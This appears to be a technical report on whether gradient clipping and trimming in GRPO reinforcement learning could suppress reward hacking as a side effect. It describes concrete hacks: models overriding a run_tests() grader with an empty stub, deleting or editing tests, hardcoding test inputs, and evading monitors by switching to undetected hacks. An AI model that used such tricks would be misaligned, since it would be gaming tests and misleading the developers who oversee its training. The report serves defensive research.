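# Gradient clipping and trimming as an unintended defence against reward hacking

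## Reward hacking and gradient filters: the background

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning model a high score in training without doing the task its developers intended. Gradient clipping and trimming are rules that shrink or discard unusually large gradients, where a gradient is the change to the model's parameters computed from training data. Engineers adopted these rules to keep training stable, protect private data and limit the harm from corrupted data, not to prevent reward hacking. But a model's first uses of a hack are unusual and can produce unusual gradients, so a filter on gradient size might slow or block the learning of hacks that nobody has noticed. It might also block the model's first correct solutions to hard problems, which are unusual too.

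### What counts as a hack

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The true reward is the score that would measure what the developers want, which they can rarely compute during training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. In the paper, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to outputs, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Choosing the proxy more carefully can narrow the gap between the proxy and the true reward, but will not usually close it.

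Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give a coding example of reward hacking in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on LeetCode programming problems. The model earned 3.0 points if its program passed the tests and 0.5 if the program compiled. They told the model in each prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would grade its answer, but if the answer contained its own function of that name, the model's version replaced the real one. A wrong solution could therefore earn the full reward if it included a `run_tests()` that checked nothing. Nobody prompted or fine-tuned the model to do this, yet hacks eventually outnumbered correct answers in all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problem set. Some of the replacement tests contained only a `return` statement, while others printed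 the test values without checking them or checked only the simple cases from the problem statement.

Larger coding environments have the same weakness. Trainers typically give the model a real repository with a reported bug, then run hidden tests on its patch. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known hacks, including changing or deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. Tests can also accept incorrect patches that involve no tampering. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 19.4% of 873 executed trajectories from one training set produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the proper fix on a case the bug report described.

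Finished models vary widely in how often they hack. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that the safety firm Gray Swan found hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because these figures describe behaviour after training, we can't tell from them which hacks appeared during training or what kept hacks out of the finished models.

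The choice of definition matters for a gradient filter because the filter acts on single responses or small batches of them, while some definitions of reward hacking apply only to a whole policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as a fall in true reward below that of a base policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for the point in training where the proxy rises while true performance drops, but cautions that an exploit can be present from the beginning, or can raise the proxy and leave quality unchanged. Both definitions apply to a whole policy. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition for single responses, in which a response is a hack if it earns the proxy reward while the loophole is open and would fail with the loophole closed.

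Some responses in the LeetCode environment solve the problem correctly but also overwrite `run_tests()`. They are not hacks under the response-level test, but training on them still makes overwriting more likely.

This report is most concerned with emergent hacks, which are absent or rare at first but which training then produces and amplifies. These hacks are hard to predict. EleutherAI, a research group, has examined whether importance sampling, a statistical technique, can estimate the probability of a hack while hacks are still extremely rare. One difficulty is that very many different strings of text count as a hack.

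### How a hack enters the weights

In each step of reinforcement learning on a language model, the trainer samples several complete responses to a prompt, called rollouts, and a checker scores them. The trainer converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than a baseline, and weights that rollout's gradient by the advantage. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a baseline, the model changes only when a response does better or worse than the baseline.

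Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common method for training on automatically checked tasks, takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

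Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the resulting update for one prompt as

$$g = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y_i$ to prompt $x$. The gradient of its logarithm points in the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Each term in the sum, before averaging, is a per-sample gradient. Its norm, or length, is the size of the advantage multiplied by the length of the log-probability gradient. (Working implementations also average over tokens and usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The formula leaves both out.)

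If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. So a hack is not directly reinforced until a rollout contains it, and then the reinforcement can be strong. For example, suppose 16 rollouts in the LeetCode environment all compile, but fifteen fail and score 0.5 points each, while one overwrites the tests and scores 3.5. The hack's advantage is about +3.87, and each failure's is about −0.26. GRPO applies the +3.87 to every token of the hacking response, including the tokens that define the fake `run_tests()`. A lone honest solution among fifteen failures would have exactly the same advantage, because the formula doesn't account for how the reward was obtained.

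The trainer averages these contributions over many prompts, and all of them act on the same weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied how this sharing affects a hack, using a tiny model and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Training raises that answer's probability on problems where the checker accepts it and lowers it where the checker rejects it, and each change carries over to the other problems through the shared weights. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the rewarded probability. When each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When one wrong answer was rewarded on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, though the ten runs varied widely and five finished below the starting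 level. At three times the learning rate, all ten runs amplified the universal wrong answer. When every problem had its own parameters, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the answer.

So ordinary averaging already works against some hacks that are rewarded in only a few places, at least at moderate learning rates. The `run_tests()` trick is rewarded on every problem in the set, so it is not one of these hacks.

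### Why developers want a defence that needs no description of the hack

The obvious remedy is to find the loophole and close it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes doing this after models retrieved bug fixes from a repository's version history and copied finished code out of build directories. The developers deleted the history that exposed the fixes, removed the spare copies of the code and protected the test files. This is sensible, but somebody has to discover each loophole first.

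A monitor, usually a second language model that reads rollouts and flags suspicious ones, can spare people some of that reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that lets coding agents hardcode test cases or edit test files, found a language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Subtler hacks are harder to detect. In one experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, a faulty checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, and the trained model learned to put a minus sign in front of its final answer without changing the reasoning above it. A monitor reading that reasoning has very little evidence of the hack.

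Under GRPO, penalising the hacks a monitor detects may reinforce the ones it misses. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts use a hack the monitor detects, one uses a hack it misses, and 11 fail. With no monitor, all five hacks have an advantage of about +1.48. If a penalty reduces the reward of the four detected hacks to that of a failure, the missed hack becomes the only success in the group. Its advantage rises to +3.87, making it the most strongly reinforced behaviour in the group.

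Experiments support this worry. When Wong and colleagues applied simple monitor penalties, most of the LeetCode runs still ended in hacking. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, saw a model abandon the penalised hack for one that their monitor could not detect. Better monitors reduce the problem, but any defence based on a description of bad behaviour leaves open the behaviours that the description doesn't cover. A rule based on gradient size is attractive because it doesn't require judging what a rollout contains, though it may not catch anything useful.

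### Filters built for other jobs

Clipping scales a gradient down when its norm exceeds a set limit. Global-norm clipping does this to the averaged gradient of a whole batch, so that one outlier batch cannot destabilize training. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) proposes a more elaborate safeguard for training that updates several times on the same rollouts. It uses a gradient-based gate meant to detect a drastic shift in the policy before training collapses.

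Per-sample clipping limits the size of each example's gradient before averaging, and is used mainly for privacy. In DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the trainer clips each record's gradient and then adds random noise, which bounds how much the finished weights can reveal about any one record. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, applied the method to GRPO. They treat a prompt and all its responses as one record, so clipping limits the influence of the whole group rather than of a single rollout. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that per-example gradients in policy optimisation can be heavy-tailed (extreme sizes are fairly common), and that clipping can distort learning when many examples exceed the limit. Privacy researchers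 treat such side effects as a drawback, but this distortion might help against reward hacking.

Trimming discards the most extreme fraction of a batch, either whole samples or individual gradient coordinates. It belongs to robust aggregation, a family of methods that combine gradients so that a bounded minority of corrupted ones cannot control the result.

Quarantine keeps flagged samples out of the main update so that people can inspect them, or so that the trainer can use them later or train a separate set of parameters on them. Ward and colleagues use a version aimed at reward hacking, in which the gradients of flagged rollouts update parameters that are later deleted. Their method relies on a monitor to flag rollouts, so it differs from quarantine based on gradient size alone.

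"Clipping" also has an unrelated meaning in this field, and the two are easy to confuse in a configuration file. GRPO clips the ratio between a token's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that generated the rollout, a method it inherits from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). This clip removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range, but it doesn't cap the gradient norm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that if the two models are identical, the ratio is one and the clip has no effect. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) presents a related but deliberate defence, which modifies the ratio clip to curb reward hacking in image generators.

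### What a size filter would have to get right

No published experiment appears to have filtered a language model's rollouts by gradient norm, or by rank within the batch, and then counted the hacks the model learned. Two papers come closest. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracks the gradient norm during training and relates it to the reward model's accuracy. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, distinguish hacks from honest responses by their gradients, but they first scale every gradient to the same length, so their method uses only direction. Much of the case for or against filtering by size therefore has to be inferred from work on robust aggregation and private training.

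Gradient clipping or trimming could defend against reward hacking if rollouts that contain a hack have larger gradients than the rest of the batch, early enough for a filter to make a difference. But it could also suppress rare skills, the legitimate behaviours that a model seldom shows at first, if their gradients stand out in the same way.

GRPO makes the second question hard. A first hack and a first correct solution, each alone among fifteen failures, have the same advantage of +3.87. Their gradients can therefore differ in size only through the other factor, the norm of the log-probability gradient. If that norm is also about the same for both, no threshold on gradient size can remove the hack and keep the correct solution.

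## The filtering rules and what each does to a batch

Four choices define a gradient filter: the unit it acts on, the measure of how extreme a unit is, the threshold, and what happens to units beyond the threshold. Engineers call many combinations of these choices "clipping". Some leave a hack's share of the update unchanged, while others remove the hack completely.

### Unit, measure, threshold and action

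The smallest unit these rules filter is the token. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule that scores each token by its effect on the model's entropy (how spread out its output probabilities are), compares the scores across the batch, and drops the gradients of the outliers. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a training recipe for models that read long documents, tries removing negative-advantage gradients by token and by whole rollout. Entropy fell faster with whole rollouts because this removed more of the negative gradient. Both papers call their rules clipping, although the rules drop gradients rather than shrink them.

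For reward hacking, the rollout is a more natural unit to filter than the token, because a fake `run_tests()` extends over many tokens, none of which has to be extreme. A token rule can also miss rollouts that are extreme throughout. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes using GRPO to train a customer-service agent built on the open-weight model Gemma 4 12B. In a few conversations, every token after some point had a gradient about 1,000 times the median, and token-level clipping did not catch these conversations. The researchers therefore dropped every sequence whose normalised gradient norm exceeded 30. These were only 1.5% of sequences, but on average they would have supplied 37% of the summed squared gradient norms in an update. Filtering rollouts by gradient norm is therefore already practical in GRPO training, though Zhang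 and colleagues did it for stability and not to prevent hacks.

When a trainer clips the gradient of a whole prompt group, as in the private version of GRPO, it shrinks a lone hack and the fifteen failures in the group by the same factor, so the hack keeps its share of the group's update. Clipping the whole batch likewise shrinks every response in the batch by the same factor.

Some methods divide the parameters instead of the data. *AGGC* (2026) clips each functional module separately, with limits that follow a running average. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) gives each layer its own threshold. Because parts of the gradient shrink by different factors, the whole gradient can change direction. This would weaken a hack only if its gradient were concentrated in the parts that shrink most.

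Filtering rules usually use the gradient norm. In a group of 16 with one success, the success has an advantage 15 times the size of each failure's. A filter on the raw norm, which includes the advantage, will therefore tend to pick out lone successes, whether legitimate or hacked. Zhang and colleagues divide the norm by the advantage, the loss weight and the number of tokens, so their filter would not drop a rollout merely because it was the only success in its group. Other rules use a rollout's rank within the batch, or rank the values of each gradient coordinate separately.

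The threshold can be a fixed number or a quantile recalculated for each batch. The last choice is whether to shrink, drop or hold back anything beyond it.

Shrinking an example's gradient can have quite different effects from dropping the example. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied whether supervised fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples chosen in three ways. Attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on random examples, and 5.8% after training on those with gradient norms closest to the median. Clipping gradients did not adequately replace leaving out the large-gradient examples, and Bach and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the particular samples,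 not only in the size of their gradients. Reward hacking is a different problem, but the same reasoning applies because a shrunken gradient still points the same way, and training can repeat the small push many times.

Under GRPO, the effect of dropping a rollout depends on whether the trainer recomputes the baseline afterwards. In the earlier group, one hack scores 3.5 and fifteen failures score 0.5. If the filter drops the hack after the trainer has computed the advantages, the failures keep their advantages of −0.26. The update then lowers the probability of those fifteen responses without directly raising any other, and the probability they lose moves to other responses, possibly including the hack. If the trainer instead recomputes the baseline from the remaining rollouts, all fifteen rewards are equal and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly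 an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the recomputed baseline in its formula for sample dropping. Ward and colleagues also leave flagged rollouts out of the baseline.

Holding data back is the least drastic action because the data remain available. Ward and colleagues' method multiplies a flagged rollout's gradient by 0 for the parameters that the developers will keep and by 2 for the parameters that they will delete. A norm test could replace the monitor that flags the rollouts.

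### Five rules in formulas

Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the per-sample gradients of $n$ rollouts, each already multiplied by its advantage, and let $\bar g$ be their mean. Global-norm clipping with limit $C$ gives the update

$$\tilde g = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \bar g \rVert}\right) \bar g$$

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) gave pseudocode for norm clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, and compared it to a learning rate that adapts to the size of the current gradient. An earlier version by Tomas Mikolov capped each coordinate separately, which can change the gradient's direction. Scaling the whole vector keeps it pointing in a direction that reduces the loss on the current batch. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls gradient clipping "almost standard" in training large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide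 to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.0 as the typical limit in reinforcement learning, with the norm taken over all parameters together.

Per-sample clipping moves the same operation inside the average:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) g_i$$

The trainer now needs the norm of every rollout's gradient, which costs more than the norm of the mean.

To drop the top fraction $q$ by norm, let $k = \lfloor qn \rfloor$, and let $S$ be the set of $n-k$ rollouts with the smallest norms. The update is the mean over $S$:

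$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{n-k} \sum_{i \in S} g_i$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean ranks the rollouts afresh for each coordinate $j$ of the gradient. Write $g_{(1),j} \le \dots \le g_{(n),j}$ for the sorted values. The rule discards $k$ values from each end and averages the rest:

$$\tilde g_j = \frac{1}{n-2k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} g_{(i),j}$$

Gaïffas and Merad (2022), in *Robust supervised learning with coordinate gradient descent*, mention coordinate-wise trimming among several robust replacements for the average gradient. They point out that estimating each coordinate takes little computation, but the errors accumulate in the full gradient. Trimming can drop a rollout's value in one coordinate and keep it in another, so the result need not be the average of any set of rollouts.

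Adaptive quantile clipping is per-sample clipping with a moving limit. Shulgin and Richtárik (2024), in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, define the limit as the value $\tau$ for which a proportion $p$ of gradient norms are at or below it. Their analysis assumes that the trainer knows this value exactly. In practice the trainer approaches it step by step. If $b_t$ is the fraction of gradients that were within the limit at step $t$, and $r$ is a rate of adjustment, the new limit is

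$$C_{t+1} = C_t \exp\big(-r\,(b_t - p)\big)$$

The limit falls when too few gradients exceed it and rises when too many do. The recommended settings in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, are $p = 0.5$, which clips to the median, and $r = 0.2$. With these settings the limit changes slowly. If every norm suddenly grew tenfold, the limit would rise by about 10% per step and take about 23 steps to catch up.

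In pseudocode, the five rules are:

```
# g[1..n] holds one gradient per rollout

global_norm_clip(g, C):
    u = mean(g)
    return u * min(1, C / norm(u))

per_sample_clip(g, C):
    return mean over i of g[i] * min(1, C / norm(g[i]))

drop_top(g, q):
    k = floor(q * n)
    S = the n - k rollouts with the smallest norm(g[i])
    return mean of g[i] over S

trimmed_mean(g, q):
    k = floor(q * n)
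    for each coordinate j:
        s = sorted values g[1][j], ..., g[n][j]
        u[j] = mean(s[k+1], ..., s[n-k])
    return u

quantile_clip(g, C, p, r):
    u = per_sample_clip(g, C)
    b = fraction of rollouts with norm(g[i]) <= C
    C = C * exp(-r * (b - p))
    return u, C          # C is the limit for the next step
```

### Ratio clipping limits something else

The ratio clip in PPO and GRPO does not appear in this list, because it measures how far a token's probability has moved since sampling (the ratio $r_t$), not the size of a gradient. Yao and colleagues write each token's contribution to the GRPO gradient as

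$$A \; r_t \; M_t \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $A$ is the rollout's advantage and $M_t$ is either 1 or 0. With a clipping range of $\varepsilon$, often 0.2, $M_t$ is 0 if the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above $1+\varepsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below $1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is 1. A token with an enormous gradient passes in full so long as its probability has not moved far.

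Every ratio is 1 on the first update after sampling, so the mask can only matter on later updates that reuse the same rollouts. Even then, it limits how fast a token's probability rises more than it filters tokens out. If it held every token to a 20% rise in probability per batch, a token that began at 1 in 10,000 would need about 47 batches to reach one half. The actual mask is less strict, because a single step can overshoot the limit and other tokens can still move the shared weights. It would also slow the tokens of a first correct solution just as much as those of a reward hack.

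The ratio clip in standard GRPO sets no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative, so a few tokens can receive very large updates that suppress them. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) limits the ratio in all four combinations of positive or negative advantage and ratio above or below 1. This bounds each token's gradient by $A_{\max}(1+\varepsilon)G_{\max}$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage. However, $G_{\max}$ is an assumed limit on the norm of the log-probability gradient, and no ratio clip enforces it.

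The ratio clip is still important when rollouts are stale. Yao and colleagues found that training on stale rollouts collapsed without it, but that a much wider range than usual often sped up learning and did no harm. The ratio clip is separate from the norm limit, and engineers can use either alone. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) lists both for its GRPO runs, with a maximum norm of 1.0 and a ratio range of 0.2. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) keeps the norm limit of 1.0 but omits the ratio clip from its main method.

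### One batch of 64 rollouts

Suppose a batch contains 62 ordinary rollouts, whose gradients all have norm 1 and point in the same "task" direction. It also contains two hacks, whose gradients have norm 10 and point in a direction orthogonal to the first. The plain mean has a task component of 62/64, or 0.97, and a hack component of 20/64, or 0.31, so the hack-to-task ratio is 0.32.

The mean gradient of this batch has norm 1.02, so global-norm clipping at 1.0 shrinks it by less than 2%, even though two of the rollouts have gradients ten times the normal size. More importantly, clipping at any limit shrinks both components by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 0.32.

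Per-sample clipping at 1 leaves the ordinary rollouts unchanged and cuts each hack's gradient norm from 10 to 1. The ratio of total hack norm to total ordinary norm drops to 2/62, or about 0.03. Adaptive clipping to the median gives about the same result, because the median norm is 1.

Dropping the top 5% by norm removes three rollouts. Two are the hacks, so the ratio is zero. The third is an ordinary rollout, removed only to fill the quota. The trimmed mean, with three values removed from each end of each coordinate, also brings the hack component to zero if we take the two directions as coordinates.

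On this batch, dropping looks better than shrinking. The order changes if the batch contains eight hacks and 56 ordinary rollouts:

| Rule | Hack-to-task ratio, 2 hacks | Hack-to-task ratio, 8 hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.32 | 1.43 |
| Global-norm clipping at 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.43 |
| Per-sample clipping at 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Dropping the three largest | 0 | 0.89 |
| Trimmed mean, three from each end | 0 | 0.94 |

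A rule that drops three rollouts removes every hack when a batch contains three or fewer, but any hacks beyond that contribute their full gradients. Per-sample clipping limits the gradient from every hack but never removes one completely. If training is making a hack more common, dropping could fail abruptly.

The two dropping rules also differ if the two hacks have a norm of 0.5 instead of 10. Dropping by norm then discards three ordinary rollouts and keeps both hacks, so the ratio rises slightly. The trimmed mean still removes the hack component entirely, because only two rollouts have a nonzero value in that coordinate. It filters by rarity as much as by size, which would help against a rare hack with an unremarkable gradient but would equally harm a rare skill with one.

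The example overstates how well per-sample clipping works, because real gradients from ordinary rollouts partly cancel. They come from different problems and have advantages of both signs. Suppose that each ordinary gradient has norm 1, but only a tenth of it lies in the shared task direction and the rest cancels across the batch. The gradients from the two hacks still point in exactly the same direction. After clipping at 1, the ratio is then 0.32 instead of 0.03. Clipping limits the size of each rollout's gradient, but a few rollouts with aligned gradients can still have a strong effect.

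### Adam can undo the shrinkage

The example stops at the gradient, but most trainers pass the gradient to an optimiser such as Adam, or its variant AdamW, before changing the weights. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2$$

It then moves the parameter by an amount proportional to $m / \sqrt{v}$ (plus a tiny constant in the denominator). If a filter multiplies every gradient by the same factor, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both scale by that factor and the step is unchanged. A global norm limit that cuts every batch by the same proportion therefore doesn't change the weight updates. The limit does work against isolated spikes, because one clipped batch has little effect on the averages.

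Adam can partly undo per-sample clipping as well, because it rescales each parameter's update separately. Suppose that every batch contains two hacks and that one parameter responds only to them. Clipping cuts that parameter's average gradient from 0.31 to 0.03, but Adam divides the gradient by its typical recent size, which has also fallen tenfold. The parameter therefore moves as fast as before.

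Real parameters also receive gradients from ordinary rollouts. Suppose these add random variation of about 0.1 to the same parameter's average gradient. The parameter then moves at 95% of Adam's full step without clipping and at 30% with it. Clipping therefore reduces the hack's effect on the weights only about threefold, even though it reduces the hack's gradient tenfold.

Adam also weakens dropping when the filter misses some hacks. If the filter removes the hacks from 99 batches in every 100, the isolated parameter's typical gradient is so small that Adam magnifies the hacks that get through. The parameter still moves about a tenth as far as it would with no filter.

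Ward and colleagues had this problem with their routing method, because Adam would have cancelled the overall change in gradient scale from the weights of 0 and 2. They solved it by computing $v$ from the unrouted gradient and $m$ from the routed one. The same fix should work for a size filter. In the example with random variation, it would restore the tenfold reduction by holding the clipped parameter to about 10% of a full step. Anyone judging a filter should therefore compare the parameter updates with and without it, not only the gradients.

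### Fixed thresholds and quantiles

A fixed threshold has the advantage of leaving a batch unchanged if no gradient in it exceeds the limit. The usual advice for global-norm clipping relies on this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if clipping occurs in more than 20% of steps, the learning rate is probably too high or the batch too small.

The limit is hard to choose. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* recommends looking at the average norm over many updates. But norms drift during training, and Shulgin and Richtárik point to federated-learning tasks where they rise and others where they fall. A limit that caught outliers in the first hundred steps may later catch nothing, or nearly everything.

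A threshold set at a quantile adapts to such changes, but it clips or drops part of every batch, even when the batch contains nothing unusual. According to TensorFlow's documentation, a target of 0.8 aims for a limit that clips about 20% of updates in each round. A rule that drops the top 5% takes three rollouts from every batch of 64, so over 1,000 clean batches it discards 3,000 legitimate rollouts. If the model's first correct solutions have the largest gradients in those batches, the rule discards them.

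The losses do not average out. Shulgin and Richtárik show that with any fixed quantile, training can settle in the wrong place, and that smaller steps do not fix this. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same warning. A small example, modelled on one of theirs, shows how clipping can remove a minority's influence. Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$. For 60% of the data the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1, and for 40% it is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, which is lowest at 0. The average loss is lowest at −0.6, where the majority's gradients have size 0.4 and the minority's have size 0.6. Clipping to the median cuts the minority's gradients to 0.4, so $x$ keeps moving towards −1. As it does, the majority's gradients shrink, which lowers the median and clips the minority's gradients further. Training ends at −1, where it would have ended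 without the minority's data. With a fixed limit of 1, neither group's gradients would have been clipped near the minimum, and training would have ended at −0.6.

The filter stops the model from learning the minority behaviour, which is what a defender wants if that behaviour is a hack. But if it is a rare skill, the model doesn't learn it either, and more training with the same quantile won't help.

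Shulgin and Richtárik remove the bias in the long run by clipping a decreasing share of the gradients as training goes on. When the gradient noise has bounded variance, their schedule reduces the clipped share roughly in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$, where $t$ is the number of steps. A filter that started by clipping half of the gradients would clip about 5% after 1,000 steps. However, this relaxes the filter late in training, when a new hack can still emerge.

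## Which rollouts have large gradients, and for how long

A size filter weakens a hack only while the hack's gradients are larger than those of other rollouts. A rollout's gradient norm has two factors. The size of the advantage depends on how many other rollouts in the group succeeded, and the norm of the log-probability gradient depends mainly on the probability the model gave the tokens it wrote. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared two answers to the same mathematics question and found that tokens with similar entropy could have gradients of quite different sizes, because the two answers had different advantages.

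### Unlikely tokens have large gradients

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so we can start with one token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it gives probability $p$ to the token it wrote and $p_j$ to each alternative. The gradient of $\log p$ raises the written token's logit by $1-p$ and lowers each alternative's by $p_j$, so its norm is

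$$\sqrt{(1-p)^2 + \sum_j p_j^2}$$

The alternatives' probabilities add up to $1-p$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal and largest when one alternative has all the remaining probability. With a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the norm therefore lies between $(1-p)\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$ and $(1-p)\sqrt{2}$.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extended this bound from the logits to the activations of every layer, assuming that each layer stretches or shrinks a gradient by a limited factor. These factors multiply across layers and can leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds on the gradient's size, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that a less likely token has a larger gradient. But when they measured gradients over all the model's parameters, the norms were roughly proportional to $1-p$.

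A token with probability 0.99 therefore has a factor of 0.01, and a token with probability 0.5 has a factor of 0.5. At probability 0.01 the factor is already 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. A one-in-a-million token thus has about the same gradient norm as a one-in-a-hundred token, so gradient size can't be used to distinguish them.

Yang and colleagues also tested how much the unlikely tokens matter to an update. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and divided the tokens into four groups by probability. Updating only on tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the model's probabilities in nearly the same pattern as updating on all tokens, while using only tokens above 0.75 gave a very different pattern. The probabilities of the likely tokens changed more when the researchers left those tokens out of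 the update than when they trained on them alone.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) gives a more recent measurement, in which tokens with probability below 0.2 produced a gradient with 409% of the full gradient's norm, and tokens above 0.8 produced one with 50%. One group's gradient can have a larger norm than the whole batch's because gradients from different tokens partly cancel when added together.

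Which tokens dominate the gradient depends on how many updates the trainer makes on each rollout. After many updates, the probabilities of unlikely tokens have moved so far that the ratio clip removes many of their gradients, and likely tokens dominate. The paper uses this to explain two results that seemed to conflict. Yang and colleagues made two updates per rollout and benefited from weakening unlikely tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) made 16, and kept or improved performance by training only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, which often have low probability. With 16 updates, the ratio clip may remove much of a first hack's gradient before a size filter has any effect.

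### Shrinking large gradients can help, but dropping them hurts

Yang and colleagues reduced the influence of unlikely tokens in two ways. One method multiplied each token's advantage by $1-\alpha(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The other updated on the unlikely tokens first and the likely ones afterwards. On the logic puzzles, the first method improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance over plain GRPO by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. On mathematics, the gain was about one percentage point, and combining the methods added nothing.

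The reweighting was mild. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value used for the puzzles, even the least likely token kept 70% of its weight. The best value for mathematics was 0.1, at which that token keeps 90%. These results suggest that a filter can shrink large gradients somewhat without harming legitimate learning, but they don't show that the much heavier clipping needed to hold back a hack would also be harmless.

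Dropping large gradients is more costly. Lv and colleagues estimated each token's gradient size by multiplying its entropy by its advantage and probability ratio, which is much cheaper than computing every gradient. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared its average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Tokens used in the update | Average accuracy |
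|---|---|
| All | 41.06% |
| All but the top 10% by estimated gradient size | 38.01% |
| All but the top 20% | 34.73% |
| Only the top 20% | 41.56% |

All the runs used one random seed, so the half-point gain in the last row may be due to chance, but the losses from dropping the top tokens are much larger.

The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) intervened earlier, during rollout generation, in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker scores each answer. The team sampled only from the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability. Performance fell substantially, and stricter settings lowered it further. The team also improved performance by giving unlikely tokens more weight, which is the opposite of Yang and colleagues' method.

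None of these experiments dropped whole rollouts or involved a known hack. But a rollout with a large gradient will often contain many of the tokens these models needed for legitimate learning, so a filter that drops such rollouts would probably slow that learning too.

### A rare response need not have a large gradient

Suppose the gradients of a response's tokens are roughly perpendicular, so that their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the whole response's gradient. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand responses could depend on one token with probability 0.001, which adds about 1.0 to the squared norm. It could also depend on ten tokens with probability 0.5 each, which is about equally rare but adds 2.5. If the rest of the response has a squared norm of 25, the single token raises the overall norm by 2% and the ten tokens raise it by 5%.

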